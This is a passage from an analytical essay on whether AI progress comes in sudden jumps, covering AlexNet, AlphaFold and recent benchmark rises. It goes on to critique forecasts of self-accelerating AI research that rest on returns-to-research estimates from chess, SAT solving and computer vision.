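Grace wrote her 2013 report while image recognition was making its jump. She found that gains in percentage accuracy diminished steeply in machine learning generally, although some vision tasks had recently improved faster. In the PASCAL VOC contests, object detection had improved slowly in 2011, and results had worsened for some kinds of object. Grace quotes the computer scientist Ernest Davis, who thought that vision and language software usually levels off well below human ability and then improves very slowly. He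 acknowledged that startling improvements sometimes occur, such as the recent success of Geoffrey Hinton's team.

Hinton's team entered AlexNet in the 2012 ImageNet contest, where programs get five guesses to name the main object in a photograph. The winning programs got 28.2 percent of the photographs wrong in 2010 and 25.8 percent in 2011. AlexNet got about 15 percent wrong. Grace reproduces an email in which Yann LeCun, a pioneer of the method AlexNet used, wrote that the result had stunned the entire field.

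The error rate had fallen by 2.4 percentage points the year before, so AlexNet's gain of more than ten points equaled a little over four years of progress at that rate, or about six years if progress is measured by the proportion of errors removed. Both estimates are rough, but they fit AI Impacts' finding that image recognition did not jump by ten years' worth of progress.

Accuracy also improved greatly that year on a harder version of the task, with 20,000 categories. Le and colleagues reported 15.8 percent accuracy, which they described as a 70 percent relative improvement, so the previous best must have been about 9 percent. LeCun already considered their method out of date by 2013.

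AlexNet did not involve a leap in spending like AlphaGo's. It was a convolutional network, which looks for the same small patterns everywhere in a picture, so it can recognize a cat wherever it appears. LeCun, who had worked on such networks decades earlier, attributed AlexNet's success to a very efficient program for GPUs, which let the team train a network in about a week on a single machine. The team then spent eight months trying ways to improve the results.

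It is also hard to judge here whether anyone cared about the problem beforehand. Grace notes that the US Department of Defense increased its yearly funding for biometrics, which includes face recognition, from $377 million in 2007 to $770 million in 2011. If this counts as spending on image recognition, AlexNet was a breakthrough in a well-funded field, but the field was a much smaller academic specialty if it includes only sorting photographs of everyday objects.

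The order of events after 2012 fits Christiano's view better. Google bought the company that Hinton had formed with his students, and far more investment followed. Christiano regards AlexNet as a prototype that changed people's minds quickly, while the larger improvements came later and surprised people less. That description seems fair, but it means an observer could have predicted the later growth only by noticing a prototype in an academic contest.

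### Protein structure, 2018 to 2020

A protein is a chain of small units that folds into a particular shape, which largely determines what the protein does. Even a protein of moderate size might have 10³⁰⁰ possible configurations. Since the 1990s, research groups have tested their prediction methods at CASP, a contest held every two years. The organizers give them protein sequences and later compare their predictions with shapes measured in laboratories. A score of 100 means a perfect match.

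On the hardest proteins, those with no similar known structure to copy, the best typical score stayed below 50 from 2006 to 2016. DeepMind's AlphaFold scored nearly 60 in 2018, and AlphaFold 2 scored 87 in 2020. Because the earlier trend was roughly flat, we cannot sensibly express the jump in years of progress.

Thompson and colleagues tried to measure how much computing power contributed. They reviewed around 200 papers from seven CASP contests but could work out the computation for only five programs. Among these, ten times the computation was associated with a score 6.7 points higher, and computation accounted for 87 percent of the variation in scores. Computation grew by a factor of about 29,000 over the period, which on this estimate corresponds to about 30 points.

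That estimate is very weak. Two of the five programs are versions of AlphaFold, which also used better methods, and five cases are too few to separate the effect of better methods from that of more computation. The computation figure for the first AlphaFold is a guess, set at four times that of another program. Groups that report their computation may also differ from the great majority that do not.

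This is the hardest of the three cases for Christiano. Biologists had wanted to predict protein structures for decades, and the 200 papers show that many groups were trying. He could reply that these were mostly small academic groups, and that DeepMind brought a kind of engineering effort new to the problem. This may well be true, but it changes his claim to say that the breakthrough comes before anyone spends industrial sums on the problem, rather than before the problem matters.

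### What the three cases have in common

| Domain | Earlier record | Size of the advance | Effort beforehand | Effort behind the advance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Go | One stone a year for 30 years | About ten years ahead of trend by 2017 | Individuals, pairs and university groups | 15 to 20 people and hundreds of GPUs |
| Image recognition | Error rate down 2.4 points in a year | Error rate down more than 10 points in 2012 | Academic groups, and government money for biometrics | A small team with one machine |
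| Protein structure | No clear trend from 2006 to 2016 | From below 50 to 87 in two contests | Many academic groups | A company team with far more computation |

None of these advances comes close to twenty orders of magnitude, so they don't contradict Christiano's original statement. But they are evidence against the broader idea that progress on problems people value is always gradual. A problem can be valuable for a long time without attracting much money, either because the benefits go to everyone or because nobody believes a solution is near.

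All three advances also used deep neural networks, so they are closer to one general advance that reached computer vision, games and biology within eight years than to three independent jumps. Counting them separately will overestimate how often new ideas of this size appear. The records of several steady domains may not be independent either, because one new technique could disrupt them all. Chess also adopted neural networks during this period, though the change affected ratings much less.

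This section includes these cases because they jumped, so they cannot show how common jumps are either. A fair test of Christiano's claim would rank problems by how much people were spending on them in, say, 2010, then count how many at each level of spending jumped over the next ten years.

### Benchmarks built to be unsolved

AI researchers now also build new tests from tasks that the best current systems fail, which is nearly the opposite of choosing problems for their long records. Scores on two recent tests of this kind have risen extremely fast.

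ARC-AGI-3 is a set of small, unfamiliar games that come without instructions, so a player has to work out the rules and the goal. People can solve all of them. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, reported in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) that the best AI system available at the test's release in March scored 0.50 percent. By late July the best score was 30.16 percent, and on September 3 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 percent.

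The last figure depends on the harness, the software that shows the games to the model and keeps track of what has happened. ARC Prize uses the same harness to compare every company's models, and Astra scored 62.7 percent with it. With a harness that used features designed by OpenAI, the same model scored 99.9 percent on the same day. This difference was larger than the gain between July and September.

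FrontierMath Tier 4 consists of very difficult mathematics problems with checkable answers. When Epoch AI, the research group that runs it, introduced the tier in July 2025, the best system solved about 5 percent of the 50 problems. QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026) reports that Astra scored 97.6 percent in September 2026 and then solved the last problem no AI had solved.

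The two FrontierMath scores come from different sets of problems. In June 2026, Epoch published a corrected version with 43 problems in the tier, after finding errors in 42 percent of all FrontierMath problems. If errors had made the same share of the original 50 impossible to get right, 29 sound problems would have remained, and a system that solved two or three of them would have scored about 9 percent. The corrections therefore cannot explain much of the rise.

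Tests like these tend to show fast rises partly because the designers leave out tasks that existing systems can do, so scores start near zero however long the field has been improving. The designers also need tasks that people can do, or answers that experts can check, which excludes many problems that might stay unsolved for a century. The record ends when systems approach 100 percent, and it covers the steep part of the history but not the flat years before it. The rise to 62.7 percent on ARC-AGI-3 would average less than one point a year if it were spread over the 70 years since AI research began.

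Percentages also make steady improvement look sudden. Suppose a system starts with a 0.5 percent chance of success, or odds of 1 to 199, and its odds improve tenfold every six months:

| Time since the start | Odds of success | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 199 | 0.5% |
| 6 months | 10 to 199 | 4.8% |
| 12 months | 100 to 199 | 33% |
| 18 months | 1,000 to 199 | 83% |
| 24 months | 10,000 to 199 | 98% |

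The system's odds of success grow at a constant rate, but most of the rise in its score comes in the middle year. The ARC-AGI-3 results fit this pattern surprisingly well. If we treat the scores as chances of success, the odds roughly tripled every month from March to July and grew almost as fast from July to September. Three results from different models cannot establish a trend, and tripling every month is very fast on any scale. But the results show no sign of a sudden jump between March and September.

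Publishing a test can also speed up progress on it, because companies want to announce high scores and can direct their work toward it. The two harnesses show how much such work can help even when the model stays the same.

Finally, people hear more about the tests that systems solve. Suppose designers build 100 tests that no system can pass, and each unsolved test has a 20 percent chance of being solved in any given year. After three years, systems will have solved about 49 of them, taking just under two years on average. An article about solved tests would report that average, although the average for all 100 will eventually be about five years.

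Fast rises on new tests are weak evidence for or against Christiano's claim. Nobody was trying to win at these games before ARC Prize published them, but companies had already spent enormous sums on the general abilities the games require. Steady progress in those abilities could produce a sudden rise on a narrow test.

Researchers could recover some of the missing history by running older AI systems on the new tests. Most would probably score close to zero, but small differences between their scores might show whether the rise had already begun. It would also help to follow every test published in a given year, including unsolved ones that few people still mention.

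## Forecasts of AI research that draw on these cases

Grace wrote her 2013 report to inform the debate about an intelligence explosion, and forecasters have used its cases in that debate ever since. Some extrapolate past rates of improvement, while others use the records to estimate how much improvement extra research produces. With the second method, changing the domain can change the forecast from runaway progress to gradual slowdown.

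### Cotra's trend

Ajeya Cotra wrote a widely discussed forecast of when AI might transform the economy. When a reader gave her arguments for expecting faster algorithmic progress, she replied that her approach was to extrapolate the past rate, relying on Grace's report and on Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown's *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*. She would then ask whether arguments like the reader's were reason to expect a rate well above the trend, or whether the trend already reflected them.

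The reader liked the point about trends but found Grace's report unsatisfying. The reader wrote that in SAT solving, factoring, scheduling and linear optimization, hundreds of researchers go deep into specific problems to find slightly better solutions, while work on general thinking depends more on pioneers who reframe the problem and find a fairly simple design that makes a lot of progress. The reader would have preferred data on younger fields of computer science, or a survey asking researchers how much recent breakthroughs had surprised them.

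Cotra's point about trends came before this objection and answers only part of it. A trend reflects whatever drove progress in the field it comes from. If new ways of framing problems sped up work on neural networks, Hernandez and Brown's trend already includes most of that effect, but it leaves out AlexNet's contribution because it starts with AlexNet. A trend from SAT solving can't include any of that effect. The reader's picture of mature fields is also too simple, since SAT solving had its revolution in the 1990s and factoring had the number field sieve.

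Cotra's two sources imply very different rates of algorithmic progress. *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2022) summarizes Grace's result as gains from algorithms 50 to 100 percent as large as those from hardware. If hardware performance doubles every two years, algorithmic performance would then double every two to four years, a 6- to 32-fold improvement in a decade. Hernandez and Brown found that the computation needed to match AlexNet halved every 16 months, which would mean a 180-fold improvement in a decade.

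### From beginner to champion

Grace (2015), in *The slow traversal of ‘human-level’*, used past progress in games to forecast how long AI would take to get from ordinary human ability to the level of the best people. Chess programs took about four decades to get from beginner to champion, and backgammon programs about two. Machine translation and automatic driving also seemed to be improving gradually. She inferred that general AI would take some time to get from the least demanding jobs to AI research, because it would combine many gradually improving skills and so probably wouldn't improve suddenly.

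Grace conceded that the games resembled each other enough that they "could easily all be exceptions." A commenter added that people may choose competitive games because players can get much better at them with training. If so, selection makes a program's progress from beginner to champion level look slow even when its rate of improvement is typical. At 50 Elo points a year, a chess program needs 41 years to get from a beginner's 800 to Kasparov's 2850. It would need eight years in a game where champions were only 400 points better than beginners, but people would be less likely to choose such a game for competition.

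She also gave a reason general AI might cross the human range faster. Chess programs gained 30 to 60 Elo points from each doubling of hardware. She estimated very roughly, from the correlation between brain size and intelligence, that doubling the size of a human brain would add about 300 points. That estimate depends on several weak steps, including an unsupported guess about how much intelligence matters in chess.

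### The returns parameter

Past rates alone can't tell a forecaster what would happen if AI systems took over AI research, because the amount of research would then change too. *Estimating Idea Production* uses an equation from the economist Charles Jones:

growth rate of A = θ × A^(−β) × I^λ.

Here A is the efficiency of the software, I is the research effort and θ is a constant. The exponent λ measures how much extra researchers speed up progress. If λ is 0.5, four times as many researchers make progress only twice as fast, perhaps because they duplicate each other's work. The exponent β measures how much harder progress gets as the software improves. If β is 1, the same researchers make progress half as fast once the software is twice as efficient.

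The returns to research effort are r = λ/β. Efficiency keeps growing at a constant rate only if research effort grows fast enough to offset the increasing difficulty. Each doubling of effort then brings r doublings of efficiency.

Now suppose AI does all the research on a fixed stock of computers. Software that is twice as efficient can run twice as many AI researchers, so I rises in proportion to A and the growth rate is proportional to A^(λ − β). If λ is larger than β, r is above 1 and growth speeds up. If λ is smaller, r is below 1 and growth slows down. With λ = 1 and a first doubling that takes 12 months, the next four would take this long:

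| Doubling of efficiency | r = 0.8 | r = 1 | r = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months |
| Second | 14.3 | 12 | 8.5 |
| Third | 17.0 | 12 | 6.0 |
| Fourth | 20.2 | 12 | 4.2 |
| Fifth | 24.0 | 12 | 3.0 |

When r is 0.8, progress never stops, but each doubling takes longer than the last. When r is 2, the equation predicts infinitely many doublings within 41 months, so something it leaves out would have to end the process. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* uses Cotra's names for these outcomes, "fizzle" for the first and "foom" for the second.

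The threshold of 1 also assumes that research needs only thinking. Epoch AI notes that AI researchers would probably have to run experiments, and that better software might not reduce the computation these require. In that case, r would have to be higher than 1 for growth to sustain itself. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* also lists a July 2026 report on how limits on parallel research could delay runaway growth even after AI has automated the work.

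### Chess comes out just below 1

Epoch AI's researchers chose the chess program Stockfish because unusually good data is available for it. Its developers estimate the gain in Elo from each new version, which gave the researchers 255 measurements of output between 2013 and 2024. They measured research effort by the number of tests completed each day on Fishtest, the network of volunteers' computers that tries out proposed changes.

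The estimates were λ = 0.392 and β = 0.476, so r was about 0.83, with a standard error of 0.15. Since r was slightly more than one standard error below the threshold of 1, the data do not rule out a value above it.

A simpler method gives a very different value of r. It divides the growth rate of Stockfish's efficiency, 55 percent a year, by that of the number of tests, 23 percent a year, to get 2.4. This method is accurate only if both have been growing steadily for long enough to settle into balance. If the volunteers had run the same number of tests every day and Stockfish had still improved, it would have given an infinite r, even if progress was slowing.

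The estimate also depends on how one converts Elo points into efficiency. *Estimating Idea Production* uses a constant rate of 99 points per doubling. The forum user hippke found that Stockfish 8 gained only about 46 points per doubling as it went from 137,000 to 17.5 million positions per move. At that rate, the same record would give an r of about 1.8. This isn't a proper correction, because the ratings come from different kinds of matches, but it does mean that whether chess falls above or below the threshold could depend on the conversion.

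Counting Fishtest's tests leaves out research done elsewhere. Stockfish's large improvement in 2020 came from a kind of neural network that programmers had developed for shogi, and Fishtest recorded none of that work. Volunteers may also contribute more computer time when Stockfish is improving quickly, so progress could lead to more testing as well as result from it. The researchers looked for a way to correct for this and didn't find one.

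Still, chess is the only software domain in which they could check whether research effort predicted progress. They found that it did, though the evidence was weaker than they would have liked. In the same check on productivity across the US economy, they could not rule out that the number of researchers had no effect.

### Four domains with one figure each

For four other domains, the researchers had only an average rate of improvement over several years. They measured effort by counting the people who published papers in each domain. Since one average rate can't determine both λ and β, they started with a very broad range of possible values and used the rate to narrow it.

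| Domain | Time for efficiency to double | Period | Median r | 90 percent interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer vision | 9 months | 2012–2022 | 1.44 | 0.82 to 2.42 |
| Reinforcement learning | 11 months | 2015–2019 | 1.58 | 0.46 to 3.67 |
| SAT solving | 2 years | 1997–2018 | 3.54 | 1.28 to 6.90 |
| Linear programming | 6.3 years | 1998–2018 | 1.08 | 0.25 to 3.10 |

In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error, and the figure measures how much practice it needs. Epoch AI says that none of the four values is significantly above 1, although the interval for SAT solving lies entirely above 1.

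The SAT figure has the weakest basis of the four. The researchers inferred the two-year doubling time rather than measuring it. They combined the usual two-year doubling time for hardware with Fichte and colleagues' conclusion that algorithms had mattered at least as much as hardware. That conclusion came largely from an experiment in which new solvers on an old computer tied with old solvers on a new one. The experiment supports a rough comparison of hardware and software, but it is a poor source for a rate of improvement.

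SAT solving has a higher r, the measure of returns to research effort, than computer vision even though vision improved more than twice as fast. This is because the number of researchers grew much faster in vision. The published figures imply that the number of authors grew by about 9 percent a year in SAT solving and nearly 90 percent a year in vision based on deep learning. A young field starts with few researchers, so their number can multiply quickly, which lowers r. An analyst who picks mature fields for their long records may therefore overestimate the returns to research effort and underestimate the rate of progress.

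Data availability decided which domains got into the table, as it did for the study that gave r its name. *Estimating Idea Production* quotes Nicholas Bloom and colleagues as writing that they chose their cases mainly by whether they could find data on both the results and the matching research. They would have liked to include the falling price of light, but left it out because the research behind it ranged from electric generators to LEDs and they could not tell how to count it.

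That rule is reasonable, but it excludes domains whose important ideas came from outside. Protein structure prediction, for example, would be hard to include because a count of structural biologists would miss the work on neural networks that made AlphaFold possible. Fields that improved suddenly after borrowing a method are therefore likely to be missing from estimates of returns, as they are from collections of long performance records.

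Epoch AI gives the most weight to chess because chess has the best data. This makes sense if measurement error is the main worry, but it strengthens any bias that comes from choosing domains because they have good records.

### What a different domain would do to a forecast

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* draws on estimates like these to give roughly even odds of self-accelerating research. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* puts r between 0.4 and 3.6, with a median of 1.2, after adjusting the evidence for limited computation and for AI systems that get smarter as well as more numerous. It estimates about a 60 percent chance that progress will accelerate, at least initially, after AI takes over the research.

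Spreading the probability evenly over that range on a logarithmic scale gives a median of exactly 1.2 and a 58 percent chance that r exceeds 1, close to the published figures. If a biased choice of evidence has inflated the estimate of r by 20 percent, correcting for it lowers that chance to 50 percent. If the estimate is 50 percent too high, the chance falls to about 40 percent. Errors of this size are small compared with the differences between domains in the table.

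*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) splits the feedback loop into three links. More research improves algorithms, better algorithms make AI more capable, and more capable AI adds to research. Growth sustains itself if the strengths of the three links, multiplied together, exceed 1. The paper measures capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score, and estimates that a 1 percent gain in algorithmic efficiency raises the score by about 0.065 points.

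They set r at 1 for language models. At that value, growth sustains itself if each extra point on the index makes AI research at least 15 percent more productive. From engineers' reports of how much AI speeds up their work, they estimated the actual gain at about 9 percent, though it seemed to be rising. They concluded that AI progress isn't yet sustaining its own acceleration but might soon.

Replacing their r with the estimates from other domains changes how much each point has to add:

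| Source of r | r | Productivity gain needed per point |
|---|---|---|
| Chess | 0.83 | 19% |
| Language models, as set by Cunningham and colleagues | 1.00 | 15% |
| Linear programming | 1.08 | 14% |
| Computer vision | 1.44 | 11% |
| Reinforcement learning | 1.58 | 10% |
| SAT solving | 3.54 | 4% |

Given a gain of 9 percent, a forecaster who relied on SAT solving would conclude that runaway growth had already begun, while one who relied on chess would think AI had less than half of the necessary effect. Cunningham and colleagues instead used figures from language models, but those figures are uncertain too. They assumed that algorithmic efficiency triples every year, but they also list an estimate of tenfold a year, which would raise r to 2.1 and lower the required gain to about 7 percent.

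They calculated r by dividing the growth of efficiency by the growth of research effort, both of which they put at a factor of three a year. The same shortcut gave 2.4 instead of 0.83 for chess. They justify it by saying that algorithmic progress has historically been smooth and steady. That premise is open to doubt, because *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* attributes most of the measured gains to the switch to transformers. In a note for METR (2026), a group that measures AI capabilities, two of the researchers say the calibration is very loose and a first draft.

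Cunningham and colleagues also consider that AI may speed up only some parts of AI research, probably those where it is easy to check whether a change helped. Suppose training a model requires two processes that use equal amounts of computation. If AI makes one of them a thousand times more efficient but not the other, training as a whole becomes only about twice as efficient. Chess, SAT solving and factoring all give quick, clear results, so their returns may be a better guide to the part of AI research that speeds up than to the part that limits overall progress.

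### Measuring AI directly

Measuring AI progress directly avoids the question of whether AI resembles chess, but the data are worse. Erdil and Besiroglu fitted a formula to published results on ImageNet, relating a model's accuracy to its computation, its training images and the year. They found that better algorithms halved the computation needed for a given accuracy every nine months, a factor of 2.5 a year. Their 95 percent interval ran from 4 to 25 months, or from a factor of 8 a year down to 1.4.

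The table of returns uses only the central estimate for vision, which is nine months. With the same growth in researchers, dividing the growth rates gives an r of about 0.5 at one end of the interval around that estimate and 3.3 at the other. The true uncertainty is therefore probably wider than the published range of 0.82 to 2.42.

Analysts who measure AI directly must also choose a level of performance, as Hernandez and Brown chose AlexNet's. Erdil and Besiroglu showed that these estimates can vary by a factor of about ten, depending on the chosen accuracy. An older network can reach an easy target with a little more computation, so the newer algorithm looks only slightly better. The older network may never reach a hard target, in which case the newer algorithm gets nearly all of the credit.

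*The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* gives estimates of r for vision, reinforcement learning and language models that fall on both sides of 1. It describes the measures of research effort and progress behind these estimates as very imperfect.

### Whitfill's selection bias

Whitfill, who also worked on the recursive self-improvement paper, identified a selection bias in the best-known estimate for language models, from *Algorithmic progress in language models*. That study compared models released in different years and in effect assumed that all developers in a given year had equally good algorithms. In practice, some have better algorithms than others, and a developer can consider how good its algorithms are when deciding how much data and computation to use.

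Suppose one company's algorithms get ten times as much out of each piece of training text as a rival's, so it trains an equally good model on a tenth of the text. A researcher who thinks the two companies have the same algorithms will conclude that ten times as much text makes no difference. When later models improve after training on far more text, the researcher will credit the improvement to better algorithms and overestimate how fast algorithms are improving.

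The bias can also make algorithmic progress look too slow. If the company with the best algorithms also has the most data, the researcher will credit data with some of the improvement that came from algorithms. Whitfill did not claim to know which pattern is more common. In his simulations, the true rate of algorithmic improvement was 45 percent a year, but the estimate was 93 percent when better algorithms went with less data (a correlation of −0.5) and 16.5 percent when they went with more (a correlation of 0.5).

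He did find a hint that the published rate is too high. In controlled experiments, where the algorithm stays fixed, the exponent for the effect of data is about 0.37, so ten times as much data removes 57 percent of the error that more data can reduce. The comparison of published models gave an exponent of 0.04, which implies a reduction of only 9 percent. The estimated rate of algorithmic progress is the yearly improvement divided by this exponent, so an exponent nine times too small would make the estimated rate nine times too high.

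Whitfill called this a first pass and said that the two exponents could differ for many other reasons. The original study attributed the difference to the sizes of the models it covered. If the correction applied in full to a yearly tripling, the true gain would be about 13 percent a year. With the same growth in research effort, r would fall from 1 to about 0.11, lower than any estimate from other software domains.

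Experimenters could remove this bias by assigning algorithms or computation at random, as Whitfill suggests.

### Predicting one domain from others

Christiano argued that someone who studies several domains will predict better than someone who studies none. A short calculation shows how much each extra domain helps. Suppose yearly rates of progress vary between domains with a standard deviation of 0.5 doublings, and a forecaster predicts a new domain from the average of n others. The new domain will typically differ from the true average by 0.5, and the forecaster's estimate of that average will be off by about 0.5/√n. The typical error of the prediction is therefore

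0.5 × √(1 + 1/n).

With four domains, the error is 0.56 doublings a year. With a hundred, it is still 0.50, because the new domain may be unusual however well the forecaster knows the others. Now suppose the way the forecaster chose the domains makes their average 0.5 doublings too low:

| Domains studied | Typical error, fair choice | Typical error, biased choice |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.71 | 0.87 |
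| 4 | 0.56 | 0.75 |
| 100 | 0.50 | 0.71 |

A forecast based on a hundred domains chosen with this bias is no more accurate than one based on a single domain picked at random. Increasing the sample from four domains to a hundred lowers the error slightly but leaves the bias unchanged.

A standard deviation of 0.5 is realistic. The four domains for which Epoch AI's researchers gave a single rate improved by 1.33, 1.09, 0.50 and 0.16 doublings a year. These rates have a mean of 0.77 and a standard deviation of 0.54, so the prediction for a fifth domain is 0.77 doublings a year, give or take 0.60. If language models became three times as efficient every year, they improved by 1.58 doublings a year, which is fast but not extraordinary given that spread.

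Two of those four domains already used deep neural networks. A forecaster using only the other two, SAT solving and linear programming, would have predicted 0.33 doublings a year, or a gain of about 26 percent. A yearly tripling in language models would be a gain of 200 percent. But if Whitfill's ninefold correction is right, language models improved by only 13 percent a year, and the forecast would have been too high.
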